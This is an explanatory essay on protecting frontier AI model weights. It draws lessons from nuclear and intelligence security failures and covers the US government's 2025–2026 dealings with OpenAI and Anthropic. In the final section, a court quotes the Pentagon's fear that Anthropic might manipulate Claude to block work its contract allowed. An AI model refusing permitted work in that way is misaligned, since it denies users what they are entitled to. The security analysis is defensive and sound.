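At Y-12, the Tennessee uranium plant that three protesters broke into, the controls were mostly equipment and guards. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security in the year of the break-in. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the alarms worked, but the guards did not respond to them properly.

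One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another used a movable camera, against the rules, and overlooked the protesters on his screen. The fixed camera that should have covered the spot had been broken for about six months. When officers heard hammering on the wall of the uranium building, they assumed it was maintenance workers. The first officer to drive up did not notice the protesters until they came over to surrender.

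Managers had known that equipment was broken. They classified cameras as less than critical, so repairs could wait, and sent officers to check on alarms in the meantime. A senior security official thought that this practice and frequent false alarms might have made the guards complacent. One contractor maintained the equipment and another employed the guards.

Government oversight was no better. Officials based their quarterly reports on the contractors' favorable assessments of themselves, and regarded Y-12 as one of the best sites in the nuclear complex. One official said he had been told not to evaluate how the contractors did their work, only whether the mission got done.

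The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that, a month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of a security test in a guard supervisor's vehicle the day before guards were due to take it. Many of the guard company's employees had received the test and its answers. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that investigators found no evidence of an attempt to cheat, but doubted the testimony of the contractors who denied any such intent.

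The protesters never got inside the building, so they didn't test the rules on who may handle uranium. But at least two officers had evidence of an intruder at the same time, and neither acted on it.

### Two-party approval for model weights

A company can enforce a two-person rule on its servers more strictly than the Air Force can on a base. The Air Force depends on people to turn up in pairs and report violations, while a server can block the release of a file until a second person approves the request, and can record both names.

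Developers have adopted versions of the two-person rule. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement about limiting outgoing traffic also listed two-party authorization for access to model weights. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to storage holding weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time.

Unlike the nuclear rule, these arrangements have the second person approve the access but not necessarily watch what happens next, so an engineer may work alone until the permission expires. A closer copy of the nuclear rule would require a second engineer to review and understand each command that touches the raw weights. An approver who accepts thirty requests a day without reading them is in the same position as the crews at Minot. Software that acts on an engineer's behalf can't count as the second person either, or the engineer could approve his own requests.

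Companies also need an exception for emergencies, such as an outage at night, but a thief could fake an emergency or wait for a real one. The Air Force's refusal to treat exercises as emergencies is a good precedent, and a company could also have someone else review every use of the exception the next morning.

The number of people with access matters as much as the number of approvals. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights if they could, and that such people occur at random. A theft then requires only one such employee if a single person can copy the weights, but two if copying takes two people.

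| People who can request or approve access | Chance of at least one thief | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 86% | 59% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

The two-party rule helps only modestly when 2,000 people have access, but when only 20 do, it reduces a small risk to a tiny one. A developer that adds a second approval but keeps a long access list still has the harder task of shortening that list.

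Outsiders can check little of this. The 2024 and 2025 descriptions are the companies' own, and their controls may have changed since. Auditors certify the general information security of many software companies, including AI developers, but the public can't learn from a certificate how many people can copy the weights or how often someone uses the emergency exception. Y-12 also had good reports until the night of the break-in. Anthropic did acknowledge in 2025 that this level of protection was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state.

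### Insiders who never touch the weights

An insider can do damage without copying a model. In March 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google software engineer with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm* reports allegations that he uploaded 500 files from his work laptop over a year while a company in China secretly paid him $14,800 a month. A two-person approval rule for model weights would not have covered those files. Extending the rule to every sensitive document would be impractical, because engineers open such documents all day.

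In a more recent case, the FBI arrested a 35-year-old Saudi employee of OpenAI in October 2026, and the Justice Department charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The FBI says someone hid a recorder in the executive conference room in San Francisco, according to Quinn's *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*. Asianet Newsable adds that the recorder was plugged into a USB port behind a television and wrapped in toilet paper.

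OpenAI says it found the device itself, used its models to help trace it to the employee, and fired him. It says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. These accounts come from his former employer and the prosecutors. By mid-October he had made a first court appearance, but no court had ruled on the charge. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake American AI, but he didn't say that a foreign state was behind it.

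If the allegation is true, the case shows that protecting only the weights file is not enough. Executives discuss research plans and dealings with the government in meeting rooms, and a recording could help a rival or tell a thief how the company guards its weights. The military deals with this risk by restricting who enters sensitive areas. An AI company could sweep its meeting rooms for recording devices more cheaply than it could escort every employee.

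### Clearances for a workforce from many countries

If the state took custody of model weights, it would probably want the people who handle them to hold government clearances. Many of those people are not American. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former think tank, estimated that 38 percent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. Some of them have since become citizens, so a citizenship rule would exclude fewer people than the figure suggests.

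Only U.S. citizens can hold an American security clearance, though the government can grant a foreigner limited access to particular secrets, up to the Secret level. If AI jobs followed the nuclear grades, no foreigner could hold a "critical" position, even one whose employer knew them well.

The damage depends mostly on how many jobs the government puts in that grade. The nuclear program leaves out cooks and clerks, and its officials must review the list every year and remove positions that no longer need it. A developer with 20 people who can copy the raw weights could probably fill those jobs with cleared citizens. Requiring clearance and citizenship for everyone who works on a model would do far more damage, since it would drive some of the best researchers to other countries, possibly to the rivals the rule was meant to protect against.

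Where personnel from other NATO countries have access to American nuclear weapons, the Pentagon requires their governments to run an equivalent screening program. Britain or Canada could vet its own nationals for American AI companies in the same way, but this would not help researchers from China, India or Iran.

Screening can harm citizens too. Someone who knows he may lose his job over a diagnosis has a reason not to see a doctor. The criteria also leave commanders a lot of discretion, since an official's "loss of confidence" in a person is enough to require his removal. Requiring a positive attitude toward the work is reasonable in a nuclear unit, but in an AI company it could screen out the employees who worry most about the danger of the models.

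Unlike a company, the government can check an applicant against intelligence files and question his references with legal authority. A company that suspects a foreign service has approached an employee may have only his emails and his word. For a small group with access to the weights, the government's help may be worth the delay. But clearances don't guarantee loyalty. The wartime atomic spies and later leakers had passed some form of government vetting.

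### Two thieves, or one bad order

The rule assumes that at least one of the two people is honest. The figures for 20 and 2,000 people also assume that people become thieves independently of one another, but a foreign intelligence service can recruit a second insider after the first, and two friends can talk each other into stealing. A company can make this harder by having the system choose the approver at random, so that a thief doesn't know whose help he needs. With 20 eligible people, a thief with one accomplice would have a 1 in 19 chance on each request that the system chose the accomplice. Otherwise, an honest colleague would see the request and might refuse it.

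Screened people don't always report each other. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, all certified as reliable, had shared answers to their proficiency tests or known about it and kept quiet. They had no intention of stealing a missile, but each had a duty to report the others.

A lawful but improper order is even harder to guard against. The Pentagon's safety standards forbid anyone to deliberately arm or launch a weapon except on valid war orders or when "directed by competent authority". Two honest officers who receive a valid launch order will therefore carry it out together. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that such an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off missile duty and later discharged him.

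The same could happen with model weights. A chief executive might tell two engineers to copy a model for a private purpose, or an agency head might tell two officials to run it against political opponents. In either case, the server would record two proper approvals. A second approver is a check on a bad order only if he can refuse without losing his job, so he must work for someone else or have legal protection for refusing.

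## State secrets that were copied: bomb designs, weapon codes and hacking tools

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of an American nuclear weapon, although the armed forces have lost several in accidents, mostly at sea, and mistakenly flew six warheads to Louisiana in 2007. The government's record with information is much worse. Since the 1940s, spies, employees and hackers have copied some of its most sensitive secrets, including bomb designs, weapon codes and hacking tools. Model weights are files, so these losses are a better guide than the government's record with warheads to how it might look after them.

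### The spies at Los Alamos

In 1943 the Army built a secret town at Los Alamos, New Mexico, for the scientists who would design the atomic bomb. Families arrived under code names, children went to school behind fences and officials monitored all communication with the outside world, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Inside the fence, scientists talked more freely because the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought they needed to know about each other's work to solve the bomb's problems.

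Historians now know of four people at Los Alamos who passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, did the most damage. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a Department of Energy history, he offered to spy for Soviet intelligence in late 1941, while working on Britain's bomb project. At Los Alamos he helped develop the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates, and gave his Soviet handlers detailed information about its design.

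Theodore Hall, another physicist, volunteered in November 1944. His material on implosion was less detailed than Fuchs's but confirmed it. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who also worked on implosion, sent what he learned through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who passed it to Soviet intelligence. Oscar Seborer, an Army technician, worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know about one another, so Moscow could check their accounts against each other.

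Fuchs spied for about eight years before American codebreakers reading old Soviet messages in a project called Venona helped expose him. He confessed in January 1950, which led the FBI to his courier and then to Greenglass. The FBI learned about Hall in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing, and the government dropped the matter because it did not want to reveal Venona in court. Hall acknowledged what he had done only after the government declassified the messages in 1995. An informant led investigators to Seborer in 1955, after he had moved to the Soviet Union. Historians did not confirm his spying until 2019, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021).

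Four members of the vetted wartime staff of a few thousand are known to have been spies, or roughly one in a thousand. Yet the same precautions kept out German and Japanese agents. Counterintelligence officers also foiled several Soviet attempts, and had some suspect physicists at Berkeley drafted into the Army to get them away from secret work. The Soviet Union did better than Germany mainly because it had sympathizers among the scientists, who usually volunteered and did not want money.

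Estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union range from one to two years. The Department of Energy history puts it at 12 to 18 months or more, and in 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* credits Fuchs alone with two years and calls that conservative. That seems high, since the Energy Department's lower figure covers all the spies together. All these estimates depend on guessing how fast Soviet physicists would have worked without help. It is clearer that they copied the American design, since the bomb they tested in August 1949 was virtually identical to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier.

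The United States could jail spies, but that would not make the bomb design secret again. Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union took four years after the first American test to test its own bomb, partly because it had to build the reactors and plants that make plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has much less to do before they can use the model.

### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

In March 1999 Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist in the division that designs thermonuclear weapons. The FBI had suspected him of giving China information about the W-88, a modern warhead. It never established this, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the government never charged him with espionage. When agents searched his office, they found a list of files that led them to discover that he had copied a large collection of secret weapon data onto portable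 tapes over several years.

In *Statement for the Record* (2000), Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh told Congress that the laboratory's network had a secure part for classified work and an open part that people could reach over the internet. Lee saved classified files with a command that labeled them unclassified. The system accepted his label, and he used a machine intended for harmless files to move them to the open part. From there he copied them onto tapes, using a colleague's computer in another division because his own had no tape drive. In 1997 the laboratory began letting staff attach tape drives directly to the secure system, so he could make his last tape without these steps.

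The tapes held 806 megabytes, or about 400,000 pages. Lee spent nearly 40 hours, spread across 70 days, copying the files. They included the programs and data that the laboratory used to design weapons, and the exact dimensions of weapons in the American arsenal. A senior Los Alamos official testified that in the wrong hands the material could "change the global strategic balance".

Lee's experts argued that much of the information was already public, but Reno and Freeh pointed out that these experts had not examined the tapes. The Congressional Research Service describes the information as not classified at the time, while Reno and Freeh called it Secret Restricted Data. Part of this disagreement may come from the born-secret doctrine, under which Restricted Data needs no official marking.

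Lee began moving files in 1993, and nobody noticed for about six years. The computers had recorded every transfer under his identification number, and investigators later reconstructed his steps from those records, but nobody had checked them while he was copying. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) lists several missed chances:

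- In 1994 the government received credible information that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes, but it did not examine his computer.
- In 1997 the Justice Department turned down the FBI's request to seek a surveillance warrant.
- In December 1998 contractors wrongly reported that he had passed a polygraph test. By his own account, the missing tapes were still in his office that day.

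The laboratory then barred Lee from his division, but nobody told the computer help desk, which restored his account when he asked. He used the account to delete files. The help desk had also explained how to delete the backup copies.

Ten of Lee's tapes contained Restricted Data, and the government recovered three. Just before he pleaded guilty, Lee revealed that he had made copies, which brought the total to 17. He reportedly told investigators that he had thrown the tapes into a dumpster at the laboratory in January 1999. In late 2000 FBI agents dug through the county landfill and found more than ten tapes, but none were his, according to NNBW's *The mystery deepens; the tapes aren't found*. Officials had no physical evidence to disprove his story. The government therefore could not undo the loss, and did not know whether anyone else had read the data.

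The prosecution went badly too. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts, 39 of which fell under the Atomic Energy Act and carried a possible life sentence. He spent 278 days in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information, and the government released him.

Judge James Parker apologized to Lee in court. According to the transcript in The New York Times, *Statement of Judge In Los Alamos Case* (2000), he told Lee that the executive branch had led the judge astray and that its top decision makers had "embarrassed our entire nation". He objected mainly to the detention. He thought that Lee had committed a serious crime and that 278 days was not an unjust punishment, but he could not see why Lee had needed to be in solitary confinement if the government was now willing to release him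 without conditions. An FBI agent had also given incorrect testimony at the bail hearing.

The Senate committee found no evidence of the ethnic profiling that Lee's supporters had alleged, but it questioned whether the government had used harsh conditions to force a confession. It also noted that the government arrested him nine months after finding out about the files, a delay that is hard to reconcile with the claim that he was too dangerous to release.

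Reno and Freeh said they accepted the plea mainly because they wanted Lee's cooperation in finding the tapes and expected a trial to expose nuclear secrets in open court. The risk of exposing secrets at trial had also protected Hall from prosecution. A theft of model weights might be easier to prove, because an expert can confirm that two files match by comparing short digital fingerprints, without showing the court either file.

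Los Alamos now runs an OpenAI model on one of its supercomputers. Copying files is physically much easier now than it was for Lee. A one-terabyte model is about 1,240 times the size of his collection and would take more than five years to copy at his pace. A modern portable drive that writes 500 megabytes a second could copy it in about half an hour.

### The National Security Agency's hacking tools

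The National Security Agency breaks into foreign computers partly by using exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in software. Exploits are most useful against "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's tools and offered the full set to the highest bidder. It published the last large batch on April 14, 2017.

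Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got all of the tools. Fortune's *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016), a Reuters story, reported that investigators were focusing on an NSA operative who had left tools on a remote computer. Reuters' unnamed sources said the mistake had happened about three years earlier and the agency learned of it soon afterward, timing that EFF (2016), a digital rights group, highlighted. The agency watched for signs that China, Russia or others were using the tools and apparently saw none. It did not warn Cisco or Fortinet, whose network equipment some of the tools could attack, so their customers remained exposed until the tools appeared online.

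The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue, the agency's most powerful Windows exploit, after learning that someone had stolen the tool. According to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft*, the warning led to the update that Microsoft issued in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. But many users had not installed it. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before the worst attack began.

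That attack was WannaCry, which started on May 12. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked their files and demanded payment in Bitcoin. It hit hospitals, businesses and government offices. NotPetya, which spread the following month, also used the leaked NSA tools. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack in the billions of dollars. The United States later blamed two of its adversaries, North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

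Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military, but a stolen file can spread further than a stolen missile. Anyone who downloaded EternalBlue could use it on as many computers as they liked and pass it on, whereas a Tomahawk can be fired only once.

The loss was still partly reversible, because an updated computer was safe from EternalBlue no matter who had a copy. Defenders can't disable a stolen copy of a model's weights with an update. If the model is good at finding software flaws, they can fix the ones it finds, but whoever has the copy can keep using it to look for others.

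Fixing a software flaw ends its use for spying, so the NSA had a reason to keep quiet about the one behind EternalBlue. In Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a former employee calls the intelligence from EternalBlue "unreal", and another compares using it to "fishing with dynamite". A government with sole custody of a model that finds such flaws would also be tempted to use them before warning anyone. A private developer has less reason to keep flaws secret, although it might do so to avoid embarrassment.

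A hacking group that Axios links to China also got hold of one of these tools, DoublePulsar. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the group used a variant of it against targets in Hong Kong and Belgium in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. Symantec does not know how the group got the tool. The company considers it possible that the group captured the network traffic from an American attack and built its own version from that. Based on the technical evidence, it thinks a theft from a badly secured server or a leak by an insider is less likely.

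If Symantec's favored explanation is right, nobody had to break into the agency. Each time a hacking tool is used, its targets get a chance to study it. A commercial model has the same problem, unlike a warhead in a bunker, because it answers questions from the public, including rivals who want to train an imitation.

### Vault 7 and the CIA's own review

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had the CIA's hacking tools and published the first documents from a collection it called Vault 7. The CIA set up a task force to investigate. Part of its report became public because prosecutors introduced it as evidence in a trial and Senator Ron Wyden obtained it from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

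The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. The task force could not be more precise because the CIA did not monitor user activity on the network where its hackers developed their tools. The agency did not discover the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. If a foreign government had taken the data and kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

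The task force described day-to-day security in the unit as "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, most of the sensitive tools were not restricted to the people who needed them, and old data stayed available indefinitely. Nearly twenty years after Lee had copied his last tape, the unit had no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA monitored users on its ordinary office network but had been slow to extend that monitoring to the specialized systems that held its cyber weapons.

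None of this broke the CIA's rules, and the network had passed its official certification. The unit's managers had put building weapons ahead of protecting them because demand was high. An AI company racing to release a model faces similar pressure, but so does an intelligence agency that wants to use one. Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of NSA documents was a warning to every agency. The NSA responded by requiring two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks, according to AI Frontiers, but the CIA's task force admitted that the CIA had "moved too slowly".

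The CIA could not retrieve the tools and had not prepared measures to limit the harm if they got out. WikiLeaks later published descriptions of 35 of them. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of the leak, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for it and for unrelated crimes. SecurityWeek reported that a CIA spokesman, asked about the report, said only that the agency worked to use "best-in-class technologies".

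The task force thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the CIA's Gold folder, which contained the finished versions of the tools. WikiLeaks had published older versions from elsewhere on the network, although the finished ones would have been easier to use. The folder had better protection, and at several terabytes it was harder to export. A frontier model is about the same size, so this is probably the most encouraging evidence in any of these cases for people who want to protect model weights. But the task force was inferring from what WikiLeaks chose to publish, and it acknowledged that it was making "educated assumptions" about the extent of the loss.

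### A break-in at the nuclear weapons agency

Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration in 2000, after the Lee affair and a review that called the Energy Department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy". Hackers broke into some of the agency's systems in July 2025.

The hackers used a zero-day flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft software for storing and sharing documents. An Energy Department spokesman said the flaw began affecting the department on July 18. He said the department was "minimally impacted" and that staff were restoring the very small number of systems affected. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) quoted an unnamed person as saying that the hackers were not known to have compromised any sensitive or classified information.

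Salem (2025), in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, reported that Microsoft had found three Chinese groups exploiting the SharePoint flaw as early as July 7. The headline goes further than the article's evidence, because Microsoft identified groups that were attacking SharePoint users in general, hundreds of organizations in all, and did not say which groups had entered the nuclear agency.

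This was by far the quickest discovery of the five. The department knew about the intrusion within days, and reporters had the story by July 23. Restoring a server does not recover documents that the hackers copied, but there is no public evidence that they copied secrets. The statement that nothing classified is "known" to be lost is a little weaker than it sounds, because the CIA could have said the same about its hacking tools for most of a year. However, agencies keep classified files on separate networks, which a flaw in ordinary office software should not expose, although Lee showed that an insider can carry files from one network to the other.

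### Guarding objects and guarding information

Warheads were easier for the government to protect than files. A warhead is heavy and sits in a vault, and a guard at the gate can see someone trying to take it out. Guards only need to delay thieves until reinforcements arrive. But someone copying a file can look like any other employee at a computer.

A stock count should reveal a missing warhead, but routine controls did not reveal that these secrets had been copied. Codebreakers exposed Fuchs, agents found Lee's files while investigating a different leak, and the CIA learned from WikiLeaks that its hacking tools had been taken.

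Secrets are also harder to lock away because people need them for their work. Fuchs had to understand the implosion bomb to help design it, and the CIA's hackers needed their tools every day. Most people who guard or transport a warhead never need to see inside it. Weights are more like a warhead in this respect, since few employees need the file itself. A custodian could protect it more strongly than the rest of the network, much as the CIA did with the Gold folder.

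### Why these cases give no failure rate

A defender of state custody can fairly object that these are the known failures of a government that holds an enormous number of secrets. Secrets that were kept prompt no investigations, and many remain classified, so four or five well-known losses over eighty years could be a very good record or a poor one.

For warheads, a rough calculation is possible. If the stockpile averaged 12,000 weapons over 80 years, the government has guarded them for 960,000 weapon-years. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if something has never happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3 / *n*. This gives

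3 / 960,000 = 1 / 320,000

per weapon per year. For a stockpile of about 3,700 weapons, roughly the present size, that is at most about one theft every 86 years. The weapons are not really independent, since thieves who beat the guards at one base might take several, so the figure is only a guide.

Nobody can do the same for secrets. The number of secrets is unknown, and so is the number of thefts, because a foreign government that steals a file has good reason to hide the theft. Historians did not confirm a fourth spy at Los Alamos until 2019. A secret that seems to have been kept may also have leaked. The American public did not learn about Venona until 1995, but Soviet agents had told Moscow about it by the end of the 1940s.

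These cases show that a model's weights would not be safe simply because the government held them. Los Alamos and the CIA had more legal power over their staff than any company has, yet at each a single employee still took the files. Critics of state custody can't use the cases to show that the government would lose weights more often than a company would, because there is no reliable count of thefts from either.

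A weapon design can stay sensitive for decades, whereas open models may catch up with a closed one within months. If they do, a custodian who keeps a thief out for half a year prevents most of the harm from that theft. But developers keep training better models, so the custodian would have to do the same for each new one.

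## Frontier models in US government hands, 2025 to 2026

Bomb designs and hacking tools are only analogies for model weights, but since 2025 the US government has also dealt with frontier models themselves. It has put a copy of one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, been in a dispute with Anthropic over how the military may use another, and forced two more off the market for over two weeks. There is no public sign that it owned the weights of any of them.

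### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) names Microsoft as the company's partner. Scientists at the three nuclear weapon laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model. On the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would move Venado to a classified network.

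Keating (2026) visited the laboratory and wrote the best account of the delivery, Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. According to Keating, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Keating gives no source for this, and the laboratory did not mention it in its announcement. A courier makes sense, though, because the laboratory's computers are not connected to the internet.

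At first scientists used o3 for many kinds of research. On August 28 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved to a classified network "earlier this year" and would now be used for national security problems, such as how plutonium ages. Keating dates the move to August. Staff at the three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, as they would a chatbot, so most of them don't need direct access to the weights.

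The move cut off some unclassified projects that had been running on Venado and shut out every scientist without a clearance. Keating reports that cutting off those projects was a major reason for the laboratory's plan to add two more supercomputers in 2026, one for weapons research and one for less secret work.

Los Alamos has custody of this copy, at a site that the government owns and a contractor runs. When OpenAI and the laboratory announced the deal, neither said who owns the copy, whether OpenAI could take the weights back, or how the laboratory would get newer models. OpenAI most likely still owns the copy and licenses its use. In his April 2026 article, Keating still described the model as o3, and by that June OpenAI's ordinary customers were using GPT-5.5. If nobody has replaced the copy, the weapons laboratories have a model well behind the one available to any paying customer.

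Authority over how the models are used is split between OpenAI and the laboratory. OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" for the nuclear work and said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. But the company can't monitor a closed network as it monitors its own service, so it has to rely on the laboratory to keep to the terms and to do the monitoring. That laboratory's computers once recorded Wen Ho Lee's copying for years before anyone looked at the records.

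Ownership could also become less clear over time. Keating writes that the laboratory now trains AI on data from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests, but he doesn't specify whether that includes o3. If it does, the altered weights might contain Restricted Data. OpenAI could then hardly take its model back or let an engineer without a clearance look at it, even if it still had legal title.

Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Keating that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". In 1946 the government already held nearly all the bomb material it claimed ownership of, whereas at Los Alamos it is a customer that has persuaded its supplier to leave a copy of the model on site.

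### Why a second copy does not protect the first

The guards and closed network at Los Alamos don't protect the copies of the model that OpenAI uses to serve its other customers.

Suppose that thieves have a 10 percent chance each year of stealing a commercial copy and a 1 percent chance of stealing one in a government vault. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both copies survive the year is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891, so the chance of at least one theft is

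1 − 0.891 = 0.109

or 10.9 percent. With only the vault copy it would be 1 percent.

| Copies that exist | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance of a theft in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial copy only | 10% | 41% |
| Commercial copy and vault copy | 10.9% | 44% |
| Vault copy only | 1% | 5% |

The result hardly depends on the assumption of independence. If every thief who got into the vault also had the commercial copy, the total risk would be 10 percent, and if no thief ever got both in the same year, it would be 11 percent. Securing the vault can't bring the total risk below that of the commercial copy. Halving the commercial risk to 5 percent would reduce the total to about 6 percent, a much larger reduction than any improvement to the vault could achieve.

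The last row of the table makes the vault look safer than it would be, because it assumes that the risk stays at 1 percent when the vault holds the only copy. Serving customers from the vault would take thousands of connected machines, which would remove much of its protection.

What a government copy does offer is insurance against losing the supplier, and the Pentagon had none when it fell out with Anthropic.

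### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's Claude models reached the military's classified networks before OpenAI's models reached Los Alamos. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how this happened. In 2024 Anthropic partnered with Amazon, whose cloud already handled secret data for the intelligence agencies, and with Palantir, a defense software contractor. The military used Claude to analyze intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. As far as public reports show, it was buying access to a model on a contractor's machines and had no copy of its own.

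Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed about who had authority over how the department used Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports, citing Anthropic's court filing, that the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy Anthropic had written for the government. In July the company won a $200 million contract. In September the department insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials say that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the department's terms, at least for unclassified work.

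Much of the argument was about hypothetical cases. A defense official told the Post that, at a meeting in January 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States. The official said Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied, in effect, that the Pentagon could call him and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense.

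Whatever Amodei said, the Pentagon's worry resembled the "always" half of always/never. An officer with minutes to act can't depend on a supplier's consent, and missile commanders disliked codes for the same reason. Anthropic was worried about the "never" half, and Amodei argued that current models are too unreliable to run weapons without endangering troops and civilians, and that surveillance law has not caught up with what AI can do. The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, but that a private company should not decide what the military may do within the law.

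At the end of February the department gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its limits. Officials threatened to blacklist the company and to force it to hand over the technology, possibly under the Defense Production Act. Experts disagreed about whether the act could compel a handover. The threats were also inconsistent, since officials were calling Claude both essential to the military and unsafe for it to use. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, thought the government should simply have canceled the contract.

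### The "supply chain risk" cases

On March 4 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, sent Anthropic two notices designating it a supply chain risk, each under a different procurement law. News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* notes that the government usually reserves this label for contractors with ties to foreign adversaries. The designations kept contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts because they rested on different laws. It has won one case and so far lost the other.

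In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation in August and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing them, and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model.

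The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing work that the contract allowed. Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but he held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

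The two rulings are strictly compatible, since Katsas thought that a designation under his statute required no bad motive on the company's part. But both raise the practical question of whether a supplier that openly limits its product is a security risk or just a supplier the government may decline to use. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor. That objection has some force, because most software suppliers limit what customers may do, and the ruling largely lets the department decide which limits are dangerous. The department's best reply is that it was already relying on Claude in operations, where a refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths.

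The case is still open. The appeals judges delayed the effect of their ruling (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026), and on October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

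The department has been removing Claude from its systems. It won the right to exclude the model, which is quite different from what it had asked for.

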